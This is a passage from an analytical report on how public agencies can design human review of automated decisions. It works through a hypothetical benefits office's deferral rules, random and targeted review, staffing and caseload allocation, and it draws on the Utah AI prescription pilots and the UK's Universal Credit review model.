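- Establishing the right answers beforehand, at 15 minutes a claim, takes 62.5 hours.
- If caseworkers catch 15 of the 50 errors, their true detection rate is probably between 19% and 44%.

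A test using about 40% of one week's savings would show the office that two-minute review misses most errors. Reviewers would probably catch a larger share of errors in the test than in normal work, because they would know it was a test and because one claim in five would be wrong instead of one in twenty. The test would be useless for this purpose without the two-minute limit.

Approval is the less certain part of the plan, because a busy council could approve a long technical report as carelessly as a busy caseworker approves a claim. Publication would help more, as it probably would have with Robodebt, because outsiders could spot what the report left out.

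### The right to a human decision

An older argument for individual review doesn't depend on reviewers catching many errors. Rijo notes that a French law of 1978 barred courts from judging someone's behaviour solely by automated processing, and that the idea passed into European data protection law. Defenders of individual review today often appeal to dignity or to individual justice, the principle that officials should judge each case on its own merits. Green cites Reuben Binns, who argued in 2020 that individual justice requires human judgement when a decision involves ethics and context. A statistical model's predictions about a person are based on how similar people turned out. However accurate they are, they cannot establish whether that person had a good reason for missing an appointment.

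The legal scholar Aziz Huq argued in the same year against a general right to a human decision. He thought a right to a well-calibrated machine decision might help people more, because human officials can be biased and inconsistent. He seems right about routine calculations. Few tenants would want an officer to work out their rent support by hand if the officer made more mistakes than the machine.

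The argument from dignity is much stronger when the claimant has something to explain. But it supports a conversation with someone who can change the result. It is therefore a poor defence of the two-minute check, which the claimant never sees and in which a caseworker approves the result on screen without speaking to them.

Individual review can also be a last safeguard for people with unusual circumstances, whom ICO guidance calls "outliers", such as Australians with motor neurone disease in the home care system. Testing in advance can easily miss them. If one claimant in 2,000 has a condition that the software handles badly, a random test of 250 claims has an 88% chance of including nobody who has it. Green's tests can show whether reviewers usually work well, but they can't replace a person who hears about the unusual case.

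Green argues that a right to ask for review puts the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to use it. Brazilian claimants appealed only about 6% of automatic refusals in 2022. An office that accepted this argument would contact refused claimants itself. A ten-minute call to each of the 200 claimants whom the benefits software refuses each week would take 33 hours, eight more than the office's 15 caseworkers together have to spare.

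## Choosing which cases a person should decide

The benefits office has only 25 spare staff hours a week, so it has to choose which of its software's 700 weekly decisions a person will check properly. One way to choose is a *deferral* rule, under which the system passes some cases to a person and decides the others itself. Unlike Canada's impact levels, which fix the human role for a whole system in advance, a deferral rule sets it case by case.

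### When a review is worth the time

For each case, the system estimates the chance that its own decision is wrong. It multiplies that by the harm a wrong decision would do and by the chance that a person would correct it. If the result is greater than the cost of the person's time, the case goes to a person. In symbols, the system defers when:

*p* × *d* × *H* > *c* × *t*

Here *p* is the chance of an error, *d* the chance that a reviewer finds and fixes it, *H* the harm if nobody fixes it, *c* the hourly cost of staff time and *t* the length of the review in hours.

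If an officer costs £30 an hour and a careful review takes 21 minutes, each review costs £10.50. If officers correct 90% of the errors in the cases they review, and a wrong refusal costs a tenant £600, a refusal is worth reviewing when the chance that it is wrong is above 10.50 / (0.9 × 600), or about 2%. That threshold changes with the harm, as these invented cases show.

| Case | Chance of error | Harm if wrong | Expected harm avoided | Defer? |
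|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Refusal, answers conflict with documents | 20% | £600 | £108 | Yes |
| Refusal by a tenant's last chance before eviction | 2% | £3,000 | £54 | Yes |
| Ordinary refusal | 3% | £600 | £16.20 | Yes |
| Small change in the amount paid | 10% | £100 | £9 | No |

The small change is more likely to be wrong than the ordinary refusal, but the software decides it because an error would do little harm. A rule based only on the system's confidence would wrongly send the small change to a person and leave the refusal to the software.

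The ordinary refusal only just qualifies for review. If officers also wrongly change 2% of correct decisions, and each of these errors does £600 of harm, the expected benefit of reviewing an ordinary refusal falls from £16.20 to about £4.60. In that case, the office should leave ordinary refusals to the software.

Two of the inputs are hard to get right. The harm figure is a policy choice, and an agency that counts only overpayments as harm will never defer a case to a person over a possible underpayment. The estimated chance of error has to be *calibrated*, meaning that about one in ten decisions with an estimated 10% chance of error are wrong. The benefits office's software follows fixed rules and produces no such estimate, so the office would have to add a trained model or use simple warning signs, such as a mismatch between the form and the tenancy agreement.

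### When too many cases qualify

If each review takes 21 minutes, the office can complete about 70 in 25 hours. If 300 of the 700 decisions were above the threshold, reviewing them all would take 105 hours.

When staff time is limited, the office ranks cases by how much harm a review would avoid per minute of staff time, then reviews them in that order until the hours run out. If every review takes 21 minutes, the office reviews the 70 cases where it expects a review to avoid the most harm. Many other cases go unreviewed even though a review would be worth its £10.50 cost in officer time.

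A manager can use the last case on the list to estimate what the shortage of review time costs. If reviewing the 70th case avoids £50 of expected harm, and the next few are similar, another hour of review would avoid about £143 of harm for £30 in staff costs. Reporting only the number of cases deferred to staff would hide this, because that number would always be close to 70.

A weekly limit can also be too loose. If 60 of the 70 cases arrive on Monday, staff will either rush them or leave some until later in the week. Because a workload that is balanced over a month can still be uneven from day to day, *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) divides cases into batches, such as a day's work, and limits how many each expert can take from each batch.

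### Matching cases to the people who can solve them

When a system has low confidence in its decision on a case, a person won't necessarily do better. If the software gets 10% of self-employed claims wrong and the available officer gets 15% wrong, deferring those claims to the officer adds errors and uses staff time. *Learning to defer* is a family of machine-learning methods that account for this. Developers train a model on past cases for which they know both the right answer and the human expert's decision. The model then defers the cases in which the expert is likely to improve on the machine by enough to justify the expert's time.

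With several experts, the method also has to decide who gets which case. In an invented example, Amira spots 90% of the errors in self-employed claims and 80% in claims with complicated households, while Ben spots 60% and 75%. Each has time for one type of claim. Amira is better at both, but she should take the self-employed claims:

| Allocation | Errors corrected, if each type has 100 |
|---|---:|
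| Amira takes self-employed claims, Ben takes households | 90 + 75 = 165 |
| Amira takes households, Ben takes self-employed claims | 80 + 60 = 140 |

Most of this research deals with one model and one person, according to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026). More recent methods include workload limits but mostly learn the assignment rule from stored data before use. The paper instead proposes learning how good each expert is at different kinds of task during the work, while keeping within each expert's long-run capacity.

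A system that keeps learning would be useful in a benefits office because officers' abilities change. Ben may improve at self-employed claims with practice, which he will never get if the system always sends them to Amira. Amira may get worse if she sees only the hardest claims. However, the system can only update its estimate of either officer's ability when it receives the right answer to a claim, and an appeal may take months to provide one.

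Good results on stored cases would be weak evidence for a public agency, because the decisions were made by officers working under the old division of labour and can't show how the same people would perform with a caseload chosen by an algorithm. An agency would need to test the rule with its own caseworkers, alongside its usual way of allocating cases, and compare errors, hours and appeals. It would also have to tell staff that it was scoring their ability by type of case, which they might reasonably resent.

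### Three ways to spend 25 hours

Choosing cases can help the benefits office even without a learned rule. Staff can use the 25 hours in at least three ways to look for the software's 35 weekly errors. The table assumes they can correct every error they spot.

| Use of the hours | Cases reviewed | Errors in those cases | Share spotted | Errors corrected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Two minutes on every case | 700 | 35 | 30% | About 10 |
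| 21 minutes on a random tenth | 70 | 3.5 | 90% | About 3 |
| 21 minutes on a targeted tenth | 70 | 17.5 | 90% | About 16 |

Targeted review corrects the most errors, but only because the table assumes that a risk score can put half of the errors into the top tenth of cases. That is five times as many as chance would put there. The advantage shrinks quickly with a worse score:

| Share of all errors in the targeted tenth | Errors corrected |
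|---:|---:|
| 50% | About 16 |
| 33% | About 10 |
| 20% | About 6 |
| 10%, no better than chance | About 3 |

Unless the score finds at least a third of the errors, the office would do better to give every case two minutes.

A score will probably work less well than hoped, for two reasons. It can only use the information it has, so it may rate a case as safe when the answers look plausible but are wrong, as in the Brazilian survivor's pension claim. It may also fail at the same time as the system it is supposed to check. If a fault fills the records with zeros, as happened in Allegheny County, a risk score that reads those records will be wrong too.

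### Why some reviews have to be random

Random review is useful because it measures how often the software is wrong, even though it corrects only three errors a week in the first of these tables. After a year, the office would have reviewed 3,640 randomly chosen decisions, enough to estimate to within about 0.7 percentage points the share with errors that staff can spot.

Targeted review can't provide that measurement. Suppose staff used to find 16 errors a week in the targeted cases and now find only three. Either the software has improved or the score has stopped working, and staff can't tell which from the targeted cases alone. The office might conclude that the software had improved while 30 errors a week were still going out in the post.

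The problem gets worse if the office retrains the score on the errors that staff find. If the old score rated claims from women on maternity leave as low risk, staff would review few of them and find few errors. The new score would then rate these claims as low risk too.

The office could give 60 reviews a week to targeted cases and ten to a random sample of the others. On the same assumptions, staff would correct about 14 errors a week, about two fewer than if all 70 reviews were targeted. In a year, the random sample would cover 520 cases that were not targeted. Staff would find about 15 errors in them if the score worked and about 23 if it was no better than chance. Ten random reviews a week would therefore be slow to reveal a failing score, and an office introducing new software should probably start with more.

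Without random checks, an agency can't know exactly how much fraud it faces. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) estimated fraud in Universal Credit advances, which are early payments to people waiting for their benefit, at £20 million to £85 million in 2021–22 and between nothing and £60 million in 2024–25. Beyond the Vote (2026), summarising a letter from the department's most senior official to a parliamentary committee, reports that DWP had no formal random enquiry programme to measure the proportion exactly. Fraud has probably fallen, but the two ranges overlap so much that the size of the fall is unclear.

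### Acne prescriptions in Utah

A new system has no record from which to estimate its errors, so an agency can start by reviewing everything and reduce the checks as evidence builds up. Utah is testing this *staged review* in medicine. In October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for acne. Adults answer questions and scan their faces with a phone. The system can choose only from preapproved topical treatments and doesn't handle severe acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

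In a Utah medical company's pilot of AI-powered prescriptions, physicians approve prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out. They then check prescriptions after they go out until the pilot reaches 500 patients, when they start checking only samples. Published accounts differ on the details. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes the company's description.

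| Stage | ABC News, quoting the company | ASCO AI in Oncology |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians separately approve each prescription | One physician approves each prescription |
| Up to 500 patients | A physician checks every case afterwards, at least weekly | Daily checks afterwards |
| Later patients | A 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or escalation | Weekly checks of a sample |

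KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* quotes the company's medical adviser as saying the middle stage covers roughly the *next* 500 patients, which adds another uncertainty.

In the company's version, the last stage combines random and targeted review. The random sample measures how often physicians disagree with the system, and the rule about side effects directs physicians to the patients most likely to need help.

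The pilot can move to the next stage only if the state approves in writing and the system reaches 95% agreement with physicians and causes no serious adverse events. These conditions are a strength, because a schedule based on dates alone would relax the checks whatever the results. But 100 patients is a small sample. Even if none of them has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. A system that physicians would agree with only 93% of the time in the long run has about a three-in-ten chance of reaching 95% in its first 100 cases.

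Whether a system passes a test of agreement with physicians can also depend on how agreement is defined. Doctronic, another company, has been testing AI renewals of existing prescriptions in Utah. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the system recommended in its first five months. When the first physician asked for more information, a second reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. The system would therefore pass a 95% test only if one physician's approval was enough to count as agreement, even when the other had asked for more information.

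In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy expects companies to publish how often reviewers disagree with the AI and with each other. The rate of disagreement between reviewers gives a sensible benchmark for the AI. If two physicians agree on 95% of acne cases, a system that also reaches 95% is about as good as anyone could ask, but it would fall short if the physicians agreed on 99%.

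Full review at the start also covered the requests that Doctronic's system sent to physicians instead of recommending renewal, which checks on issued prescriptions would have missed. The physicians considered 31% of these escalations overly cautious. Escalating too often is also an error, because it takes physicians' time from patients who need it more. The company can adjust the system to approve more requests, though each adjustment makes the earlier results a little less relevant.

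Nolla Health also has a conflict of interest, because it saves money when the checks become lighter. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes the company "fully responsible" for monitoring, and its chief medical adviser is on the team of physicians overseeing the pilot. The state's written approval is therefore an important safeguard. Doctronic's pilot was still in its first phase after seven months, which suggests that moving to the next phase is not automatic.

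Applying staged review to the benefits office shows how much depends on the conditions for moving on. Another Utah pilot, by a company called Legion, requires more than 98% agreement over its first 250 renewal requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. The benefits software gets 5% of decisions wrong. Even if reviewers caught every error, it would have:

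- about a 60% chance of passing Nolla Health's 95% test over 100 cases;
- less than a 1% chance of passing Legion's first test.

Benefits decisions may need the stricter test. A patient with the wrong acne cream can stop using it, and a physician who checks the case a week later can prescribe another. But a tenant wrongly refused help with the rent may have fallen into arrears before anyone checks the decision. The benefits office could start by checking refusals before they take effect and small changes in payment afterwards.

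### A model that picks Universal Credit claims

In the UK, the DWP is testing an AI model that identifies claims for Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes, that staff should review. Claimants would want a person's attention in the earlier examples, but many would rather avoid these reviews. The department says that staff will make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

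Targeted Case Reviews check claims that the department thinks may be incorrect. The Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that the department may be paying the person too much or too little, or that there may be fraud.

Less than a month before that news report, the department told Parliament that it did not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). The two statements are compatible, because a review is not a fraud investigation, but the denial covers only direct referrals. A model could still select a claim for review, and the reviewer could then refer it to investigators.

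The promise that staff decide also offers limited reassurance, because the model helps determine who has to go through a review. Claimants still lose time when the reviewer finds nothing wrong, and accurate reviewers don't remove bias in the selection.

Suppose two groups each have 10,000 claimants, and 5% of the claims in each group are wrong. A model selects 1,000 people from one group and 200 from the other, and within each group it does no better than chance at picking out the wrong claims.

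| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claims reviewed | 1,000 | 200 |
| Errors found | 50 | 10 |
| Correct claims reviewed | 950 | 190 |
| Errors per 100 reviews | 5 | 5 |

Staff find five times as many errors in group A, although its members are no more likely to have an incorrect claim. A department that counted only the errors found would conclude that the model's focus on group A was justified. It could detect the imbalance by comparing errors per 100 reviews, but this comparison is less reliable when the model is better at finding errors in one group than in the other. Reviewing a random sample from both groups would show how common errors are in each.

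Ben Spencer, the MP who asked the parliamentary question, requested figures of this kind: how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year, what proportion had been upheld, and how the rates varied by protected characteristics, such as sex or race. The department said that no model made such referrals, so it gave no figures. That reason will not apply to the model it is now testing.

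According to the same answer, the department has committed to gross savings of £14.6 billion from fraud, error and debt activity by the end of 2030–31, and is investing in up to 3,000 extra counter-fraud staff. More staff should make it easier to look properly at the claims the model selects. But if the department judged the model by the money it saved, it would have no incentive to find claimants who were receiving too little, even though reviews are supposed to find them too. Publishing how many reviews led to a higher payment would show whether this was happening.

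### People at the bottom of the list

Ranking cases by risk also raises a fairness question that better predictions don't resolve. In *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, Moon and Guha (2026) analysed how public agencies hand out scarce resources, such as housing, and compared two simple methods.

Under *hierarchical* prioritisation, an agency serves everyone in the highest-ranked group, then everyone in the next, until nothing is left. People in the group where the supply runs out have an equal chance of getting what remains, and everyone ranked below them has no chance. Under *weighted* prioritisation, each group gets a fixed share of the supply, so even people in a low-priority group have some chance.

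Moon and Guha used shelter data from a large North American city to show how the same gap can look small or large depending on how it is measured. They imagined a scheme that ranked families above single adults. If there were homes for only 5% of people, strict ranking would house 5.5% of refugees and 4.4% of others. The scheme ignores refugee status, and the gap appears only because refugees make up different shares of the two groups. A policymaker might well ignore a gap of about one percentage point, but someone waiting for a home might see that refugees were 26% more likely to get one. Giving families 70% of the homes and single adults 30% would reduce that figure to 13%. The weights were arbitrary, and the example describes possible schemes, not how the city allocated homes.

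Moon and Guha's reasoning plausibly extends to review by caseworkers, which they did not study, because staff attention is also scarce. Suppose that 50 of the 700 decisions in the benefits office are high risk, 150 are medium and 500 are low, and that staff have time to review 70. The weighted scheme gives 60% of the reviews to the high-risk group, 30% to the medium and 10% to the low.

| Chance of a review | High risk | Medium risk | Low risk |
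|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Strict ranking | 100% | 13% | 0% |
| Strict ranking, with 20 more high-risk cases | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Weighted | 84% | 14% | 1.4% |
| Weighted, with 20 more high-risk cases | 60% | 14% | 1.4% |

Under strict ranking, a small increase in high-risk cases means that medium-risk cases no longer get reviewed, even though the claims themselves have not changed. Low-risk cases are never reviewed, so if 1.5% of those decisions are wrong, reviewers will miss errors affecting seven or eight people a week, and they may be the same kinds of people every week.

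If errors affect 32% of the high-risk decisions and 7.5% of the medium-risk ones, strict ranking corrects about 16 errors a week and the weighted scheme about 14. The two extra people whose errors go uncorrected matter as much as the people at the bottom of the list. Moon and Guha don't reject prioritisation, and they note that a lottery may be hard to defend when some people need help far more urgently than others. The benefits office has another reason besides fairness to use weights, because the seven low-risk reviews can also serve as a random sample for checking whether the low-risk label is accurate.

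The comparison with housing works best for refused claimants, who gain from a second look. In Universal Credit reviews, being high on the list is a disadvantage, because people there have to prove their claims again. The comparison also omits people who ask for a review themselves. The benefits office could let any refused claimant speak to a caseworker, whatever their score, but at ten minutes a call, 20 callers a week would use more than three of its 25 hours, enough time for about ten reviews.

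## Redesigning jobs, staffing and powers around the AI system

With 15 caseworkers, the benefits office needs every available hour to carry out 25 hours of targeted review a week, which leaves no spare time for busy weeks. As well as choosing the right cases, the office therefore has to reconsider how many people it employs, what they do and what they have the authority to change.

### From coal mines to casework

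The idea of designing jobs and machines together comes from British coal mining. Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, describes how the industry was adding machinery in the late 1940s without a matching rise in productivity, while absenteeism averaged 20%. Under the mechanised "longwall" method, each man did a single task and supervisors coordinated the work. In one Yorkshire seam, miners had instead formed groups that swapped roles and shifts and largely ran themselves. These groups had low absenteeism, few accidents and high productivity. Trist and Ken Bamforth, a former miner, published their study of longwall mining in 1951.

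They concluded that a technology doesn't dictate one way of organising the work. *Sociotechnical design* therefore means choosing the technology and the organisation of work together. One seam with unusually good roof control is weak evidence for so general a claim, but later researchers turned the idea into a method. Mumford's *Socio-Technical Design* summarises nine principles that Albert Cherns set out in 1976. The table applies seven of them to the benefits office.

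| Cherns's principle | In the benefits office |
|---|---|
| The design process should fit its aims | Caseworkers help design and buy the software |
| Control problems close to where they arise | Whoever spots a wrong result can change it |
| Keep more skills than the daily work needs | Caseworkers still decide some routine claims |
| Boundaries should let knowledge through | Each handover has a named owner |
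| Information goes first to those who act on it | Caseworkers learn how their overrides turned out |
| Support should reinforce the behaviour wanted | Nobody judges reviewers on files closed |
| Design never stops | Repeated overrides lead to new rules |

Many companies tried this approach in the 1970s, but Mumford writes that few of their efforts had lasting success. Managers thought bureaucracy was safer. Italian managers returned to tightly controlled production after the economic crisis of 1974.

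Parker and Grote (2020), in *Automation, Algorithms, and Beyond*, apply the same reasoning to AI. They cite a 1990 study of factories by Toby Wall and colleagues, which compared machine operators who could fix problems themselves to operators who only monitored the machines and left problems to specialists. Systems performed better and operators had higher well-being when operators had control, especially where problems were common. This supports giving caseworkers the power to correct the AI system's results, although a factory operator soon sees whether a fix has worked, while a caseworker may have to wait months for an appeal to find out.

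In *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI*, Herrmann (2024) says staff should be able to veto an AI system's output and to interrupt part of a process without stopping all of it. Both design rules come from other guidelines, and only one of the 13 cases behind the original set involved problems with AI.

Without such rules, redesign can easily produce leftover allocation again. Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*, asked a language model to redesign 10,000 UK Civil Service roles. The redesigns cut administration from 30% to 24.6% of working time and raised assurance, mostly reviewing AI output, from 8.7% to 14.5%. In a second exercise, the model removed one post from each of 80 teams, never a senior one. Junior posts fell by 13.6%, often because the role had little decision-making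 authority.

A model made these proposals in single runs, and no manager has validated them. They still show a risk, because they remove the posts of the juniors who would be checking AI output in ten years' time. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) warns against leaving people with only marginal tasks.

### Nineteen caseworkers, not fifteen

Staffing by hours means adding up the remaining work and dividing it by the hours each person can sensibly be busy. Complex claims take 425 hours and targeted review takes 25, for a total of 450. At 80% utilisation, the office needs 450 / 0.8, or about 563 staff hours, which is 19 caseworkers at 30 hours each. Automation therefore saves six posts, but the office cut ten.

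The method requires little more than timing a sample of each kind of claim. It fails when the timings go out of date. If complex claims take 90 minutes instead of 85, the office needs 20 people.

It also fails if the manager leaves out work that arrives later, such as the reviews that refused claimants request. At an hour and a half each, these reviews already take 18 hours a week, but the officer who does them has only 12 hours available. The table includes enough extra staff time to bring utilisation for reviews down to 80% as well.

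| Refusals a week | Share asking for review | Review work, hours | Extra staff hours needed | Caseworker posts, with extra review staff | Posts saved, of 25 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 6% | 9 | 0 | 19 | 6 |
| 200 | 6% | 18 | 10.5 | 20 (19.1) | 5 |
| 200 | 12% | 36 | 33 | 20 (19.9) | 5 |
| 200 | 20% | 60 | 63 | 21 (20.9) | 4 |

The first row shows what the office would gain if a clearer form brought refusals back to their old level. The third and fourth rows could result from an improvement, such as letters that properly explain how to object. Tribunal hearings would add more work, some of it for the agency's own representative.

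### Caps and equal caseloads

A caseload cap limits each caseworker's work, because one person can be overloaded even when there are enough staff overall. A cap set at 80% of 30 hours allows 24 hours of work, or about 17 complex claims of average length.

A workload cap works poorly when it counts claims. Suppose most claims take 50 minutes and a few take 400. A caseworker with 17 short claims has 14 hours of work, while a colleague with 13 short claims and four long ones has 37.5. Both have 17 claims and are within the cap. A cap in hours avoids this problem, but it doesn't add staff. If complex claims rise to 330 a week, 19 caseworkers at the cap will leave about 26 claims a week unassigned. Those claims go on a waiting list, where managers can see the overload more easily than on caseworkers' desks.

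Peru's environmental enforcement agency tested using an algorithm to even out the work. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports a field experiment with 1,405 cases and 95 legal analysts in the second half of 2023. Some analysts received cases from their managers as before, while others received lists from an optimisation program that used case complexity, deadlines and expected working times. Separately, the researchers randomly chose which cases showed suggested completion dates.

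Analysts finished about 40% of cases on time when managers assigned them, and the rate was about 5 percentage points lower with the algorithm's lists. The suggested dates raised the on-time rate by about 4 points, mainly for cases that managers had assigned. Neither change affected fines, appeal rates or the results of appeals, so the managers' advantage doesn't seem to have come from careless work.

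Ferreira and Cermeño León conclude that managers gave complex cases to experienced analysts, and that the algorithm did not preserve this matching. The algorithm had no data on which analysts wrote well or coped under pressure. The test also put it at a disadvantage, because 34 of the planned 104 analysts had not been hired when the agency drew up the lists. The study compares one algorithm with one group of managers, and the treatment removed managers' judgement and equalised workloads at the same time. Ferreira and Cermeño León note that an algorithm whose suggestions managers could override might do better.

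The benefits office could adopt the part that worked, in which the AI system shows the manager each person's hours and suggests dates, and the manager matches people to claims. But always giving the hardest cases to the best people has a drawback. *Improving and Balancing Task Allocation with Market Design* (Highsmith, 2026) cites a survey of American foster care staff in which experienced caseworkers became "overwhelmed" by repeated difficult assignments.

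Many foster care agencies assign cases by rotation, with the next case going to whoever has waited longest. This evens out the number of cases each caseworker gets over time but ignores what they are good at or find hard. One caseworker in the survey, who had once had a baby on their caseload die, was grateful that the manager asked before assigning them another case with a baby.

Highsmith proposes a compromise in which caseworkers state which kinds of case they prefer, and a program gives each of them play money to buy shares in future cases. The program adjusts the budgets so that everyone gets an equal share in the long run, though a caseworker could expect to be up to about four cases away from that share in a quarter. In simulations, caseworkers were better off than under rotation.

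When agencies use caseworkers' stated preferences to assign cases, they can balance workloads by the number of cases or by their difficulty. Difficulty is the fairer measure of work, but balancing by it can leave a caseworker with much to gain from misstating preferences, even in a large office. If cases count equally, the most a caseworker could gain this way shrinks as the office grows.

Caseworkers may also not be best at the cases they prefer. Highsmith offers a way to predict whether the scheme would raise or lower productivity, using existing records and a one-question survey. In simulations with around 20 workers, roughly the size of the benefits office, the prediction had the right direction about 90% of the time. All of this is theory and simulation, and Highsmith says using it in the field would need more research and testing.

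*Reforming Rotations* (Baron, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) studied the investigators who decide whether a child should enter foster care. The researchers used Michigan records from 2008 to 2016 to estimate which investigators did better on high-risk and low-risk cases, and surveyed investigators about how burdensome they found each kind. Their rule for assigning cases uses both the performance estimates and the survey answers. In simulations, it cut unnecessary placements by up to 14% and also reduced missed maltreatment, without leaving any investigator worse off than under rotation.

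A simpler rule, which only fixed the number of cases each investigator received, did even better on placements. But it made 27% of investigators worse off by at least 10%, because investigators with the same number of cases can have very different burdens. Some of them might leave a service that already struggles to keep staff, and the simulation doesn't include the harm this would cause.

An AI system that assigns cases can even out staff caseloads without reducing output. *SMaRT* (2026) simulates assigning cases to mediators in Kenya's courts. When the system had to learn each mediator's ability from results, one adjustment made caseloads more equal and raised agreement rates, probably because spreading the cases helped the system identify good mediators sooner.

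### Time for review, and who does it

A minimum review time protects staff from pressure to approve files unread. The office could set 21 minutes for refusals and five for small changes in payment. A longer minimum isn't always safer, because staff review fewer files. At 30 minutes each, they could review 50 files in the 25 hours instead of about 70. Since reviewers are assumed to spot 90% of errors in 21 minutes, the extra time would probably not make up for the 20 files left unreviewed. Staff can leave a file on the screen while they do something else, so the office still has to test whether they catch known errors.

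Whoever does the reviews needs protection from output targets. A 21-minute review takes a quarter as long as a complex claim, so reviewing carefully counts against a caseworker who is judged on claims completed. A separate review team would remove that conflict, but Cherns wanted the group that experiences a problem to solve it, and in the factory study, leaving problems to specialists worked less well. A separate team may also become less familiar with ordinary claims.

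Rotation is one way around this. Twenty-five hours is close to one person's working week, so the 19 caseworkers could take turns reviewing for a week each, during which nobody would count their output. They should find it easier to be frank because they would be checking the software, not their colleagues. However, changing the reviewer every week would reduce continuity, so recurring errors would take longer to notice.

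### Overrides that lead to new rules

A written reason for each override lets the agency see why staff disagree with the software. In the benefits office, 15 overrides a week at ten minutes each would take only 2.5 hours. But only staff who disagree have to do this extra work, as happened with Polish job-centre counsellors. The office could count those ten minutes as casework, and ask for a short reason for accepting a result in a random tenth of reviews, so that agreeing sometimes takes work too.

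Reasons are of little use unless someone acts on them. Suppose one badly worded question causes ten of the software's 35 weekly errors. Rewording it would remove all ten, whereas correcting ten errors through random review would take about 78 hours every week.

The office therefore needs a way to pass problems recorded in the override log to the people who maintain the rules. For instance, if staff give the same reason for five overrides in a month, the rules team could have 20 working days to change the rule or explain in writing why not. Four hours a week would be enough to sort the log and prepare the cases, though this figure is an assumption. Where the disputed rule is in legislation, as with Australian home care funding, the cases must also go to the department that can propose an amendment.

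Someone has to reassess a sample of the overridden cases before the software learns from them. Staff sometimes override for bad reasons, including stereotypes, and a system that copied those decisions would apply one officer's prejudice to every claimant.

### Routine claims by hand, and handovers with a name

If caseworkers decide 70 routine claims a week by hand to stay in practice, each gets about four. The office can also run the software on the same claims without showing staff the result, so that every disagreement reveals a mistake by either staff or the software. The exercise fails if busy staff rush these claims because the software could have done them. It is also slightly unfair to the 70 claimants, who wait longer for an answer, so the office should choose them at random. Trainees should decide a good share of the claims.

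Handovers need attention because cases can get lost between two functions that each work well. In the longwall mines, each man had his own task and only the supervisor saw the whole cycle. The benefits office has similar gaps between the software and the caseworkers, and between the caseworkers and the review officer. A named owner for each handover would compare the number of cases sent with the number received, and check the age of the oldest case. If the software sends 70 files on Friday and 64 appear on Monday, the owner has to find the other six.

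Naming an owner for the software is the cheapest of the proposals and perhaps the easiest to fake, because an agency can appoint someone to take the blame without giving them the power to stop the software or move staff.

### Staff in design and procurement

Caseworkers have the most influence over a system before the agency signs the contract. Parker and Grote want agencies to apply human-centred design principles when they buy technology, and to teach the people who choose it how jobs work. The benefits office's contract might give staff access to the override log and fix the price and deadline for changing a rule. Once the contract is in force, the supplier has much less reason to agree to these terms.

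*Navigating AI Implementation in Local Government* (Heinisuo, Kuoppakangas and Stenvall, 2025) examines how public employees in the Finnish city of Oulu experienced the development of a chatbot they were involved in. It argues that staff should help decide what an AI system is for, and that employees may only act as though they believe in a purpose imposed by managers. Because the study is qualitative and covers one city, it can explain how such tensions arise but can't show that staff participation leads to fewer wrong decisions.

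Participation can also be hollow. Mumford reports that consultants criticised Germany's 1970s programme for leaving everything to trade unions and excluding shop-floor workers. Danish experience suggested that change was extremely difficult while a company was laying people off. Caseworkers asked to help design software are unlikely to be candid if their office is planning to dismiss ten of them.

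The benefits office could instead wait for people to leave. Ledingham and colleagues note that 74% of those who left the UK Civil Service in 2026 resigned or retired. If one in ten caseworkers leaves each year, the office will lose six posts in a little over two years without dismissing anyone. This delays the savings, but the office has spare staff while it knows least about the software's errors.

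### Training staff in two Brazilian offices

An agency could also leave jobs as they are and train people to use AI well. *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (Gomes, 2026) describes a 20-hour course for public employees in Brazil's Federal District. It covers how language models work, how to write instructions for them, which tasks suit them, and the rules on confidential data. After removing identifying details, staff used free versions of commercial tools, loaded with the relevant legislation, to help draft documents. People reviewed every draft.

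| | Health department's control office | Economic development department's control unit |
|---|---:|---:|
| Years compared | 2023 and 2024 | 2024 and 2025 |
| Average processing time, days | 17.9 → 14.7 | 34 → 17 |
| Change in time | −18.2% | −50% |
| Cases processed | 1,752 → 1,581 | 256 → 336 |

In the health office, the number of cases fell by about 10%, which could explain much of the improvement. If staff had been busy 95% of the time, 10% less work would have cut the waiting multiple from 19 to about 6. The comparison year also included an emergency in which a batch of cases close to their legal time limit arrived at once.

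Gomes calculates that processing cases faster freed capacity for about 352 more. But Gomes counts the days a case spends in the office as days of work, and a file that sits in a tray for a week uses no staff time. The records don't show how many hours the staff saved.

The second office provides stronger evidence, because it handled more cases in half the time and increased its technical reports from 66 to 122. But neither comparison had a control group. Gomes also took charge of each office at the start of the period, reorganised its workflow, taught the course and signed the report that supplied the first office's results. The paper acknowledges these overlaps and says its design can't separate the effect of the training from that of new management.

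The health office's report recorded no problems with AI, which is weak evidence of accuracy unless someone looked for errors. In the second office, the drafter, a supervisor and the signatory each reviewed every document. If each independently caught 30% of errors, together they would catch 66%. If the supervisor and signatory relied on the drafter's review and each caught only 10% of the errors that reached them, the three would catch 43%.

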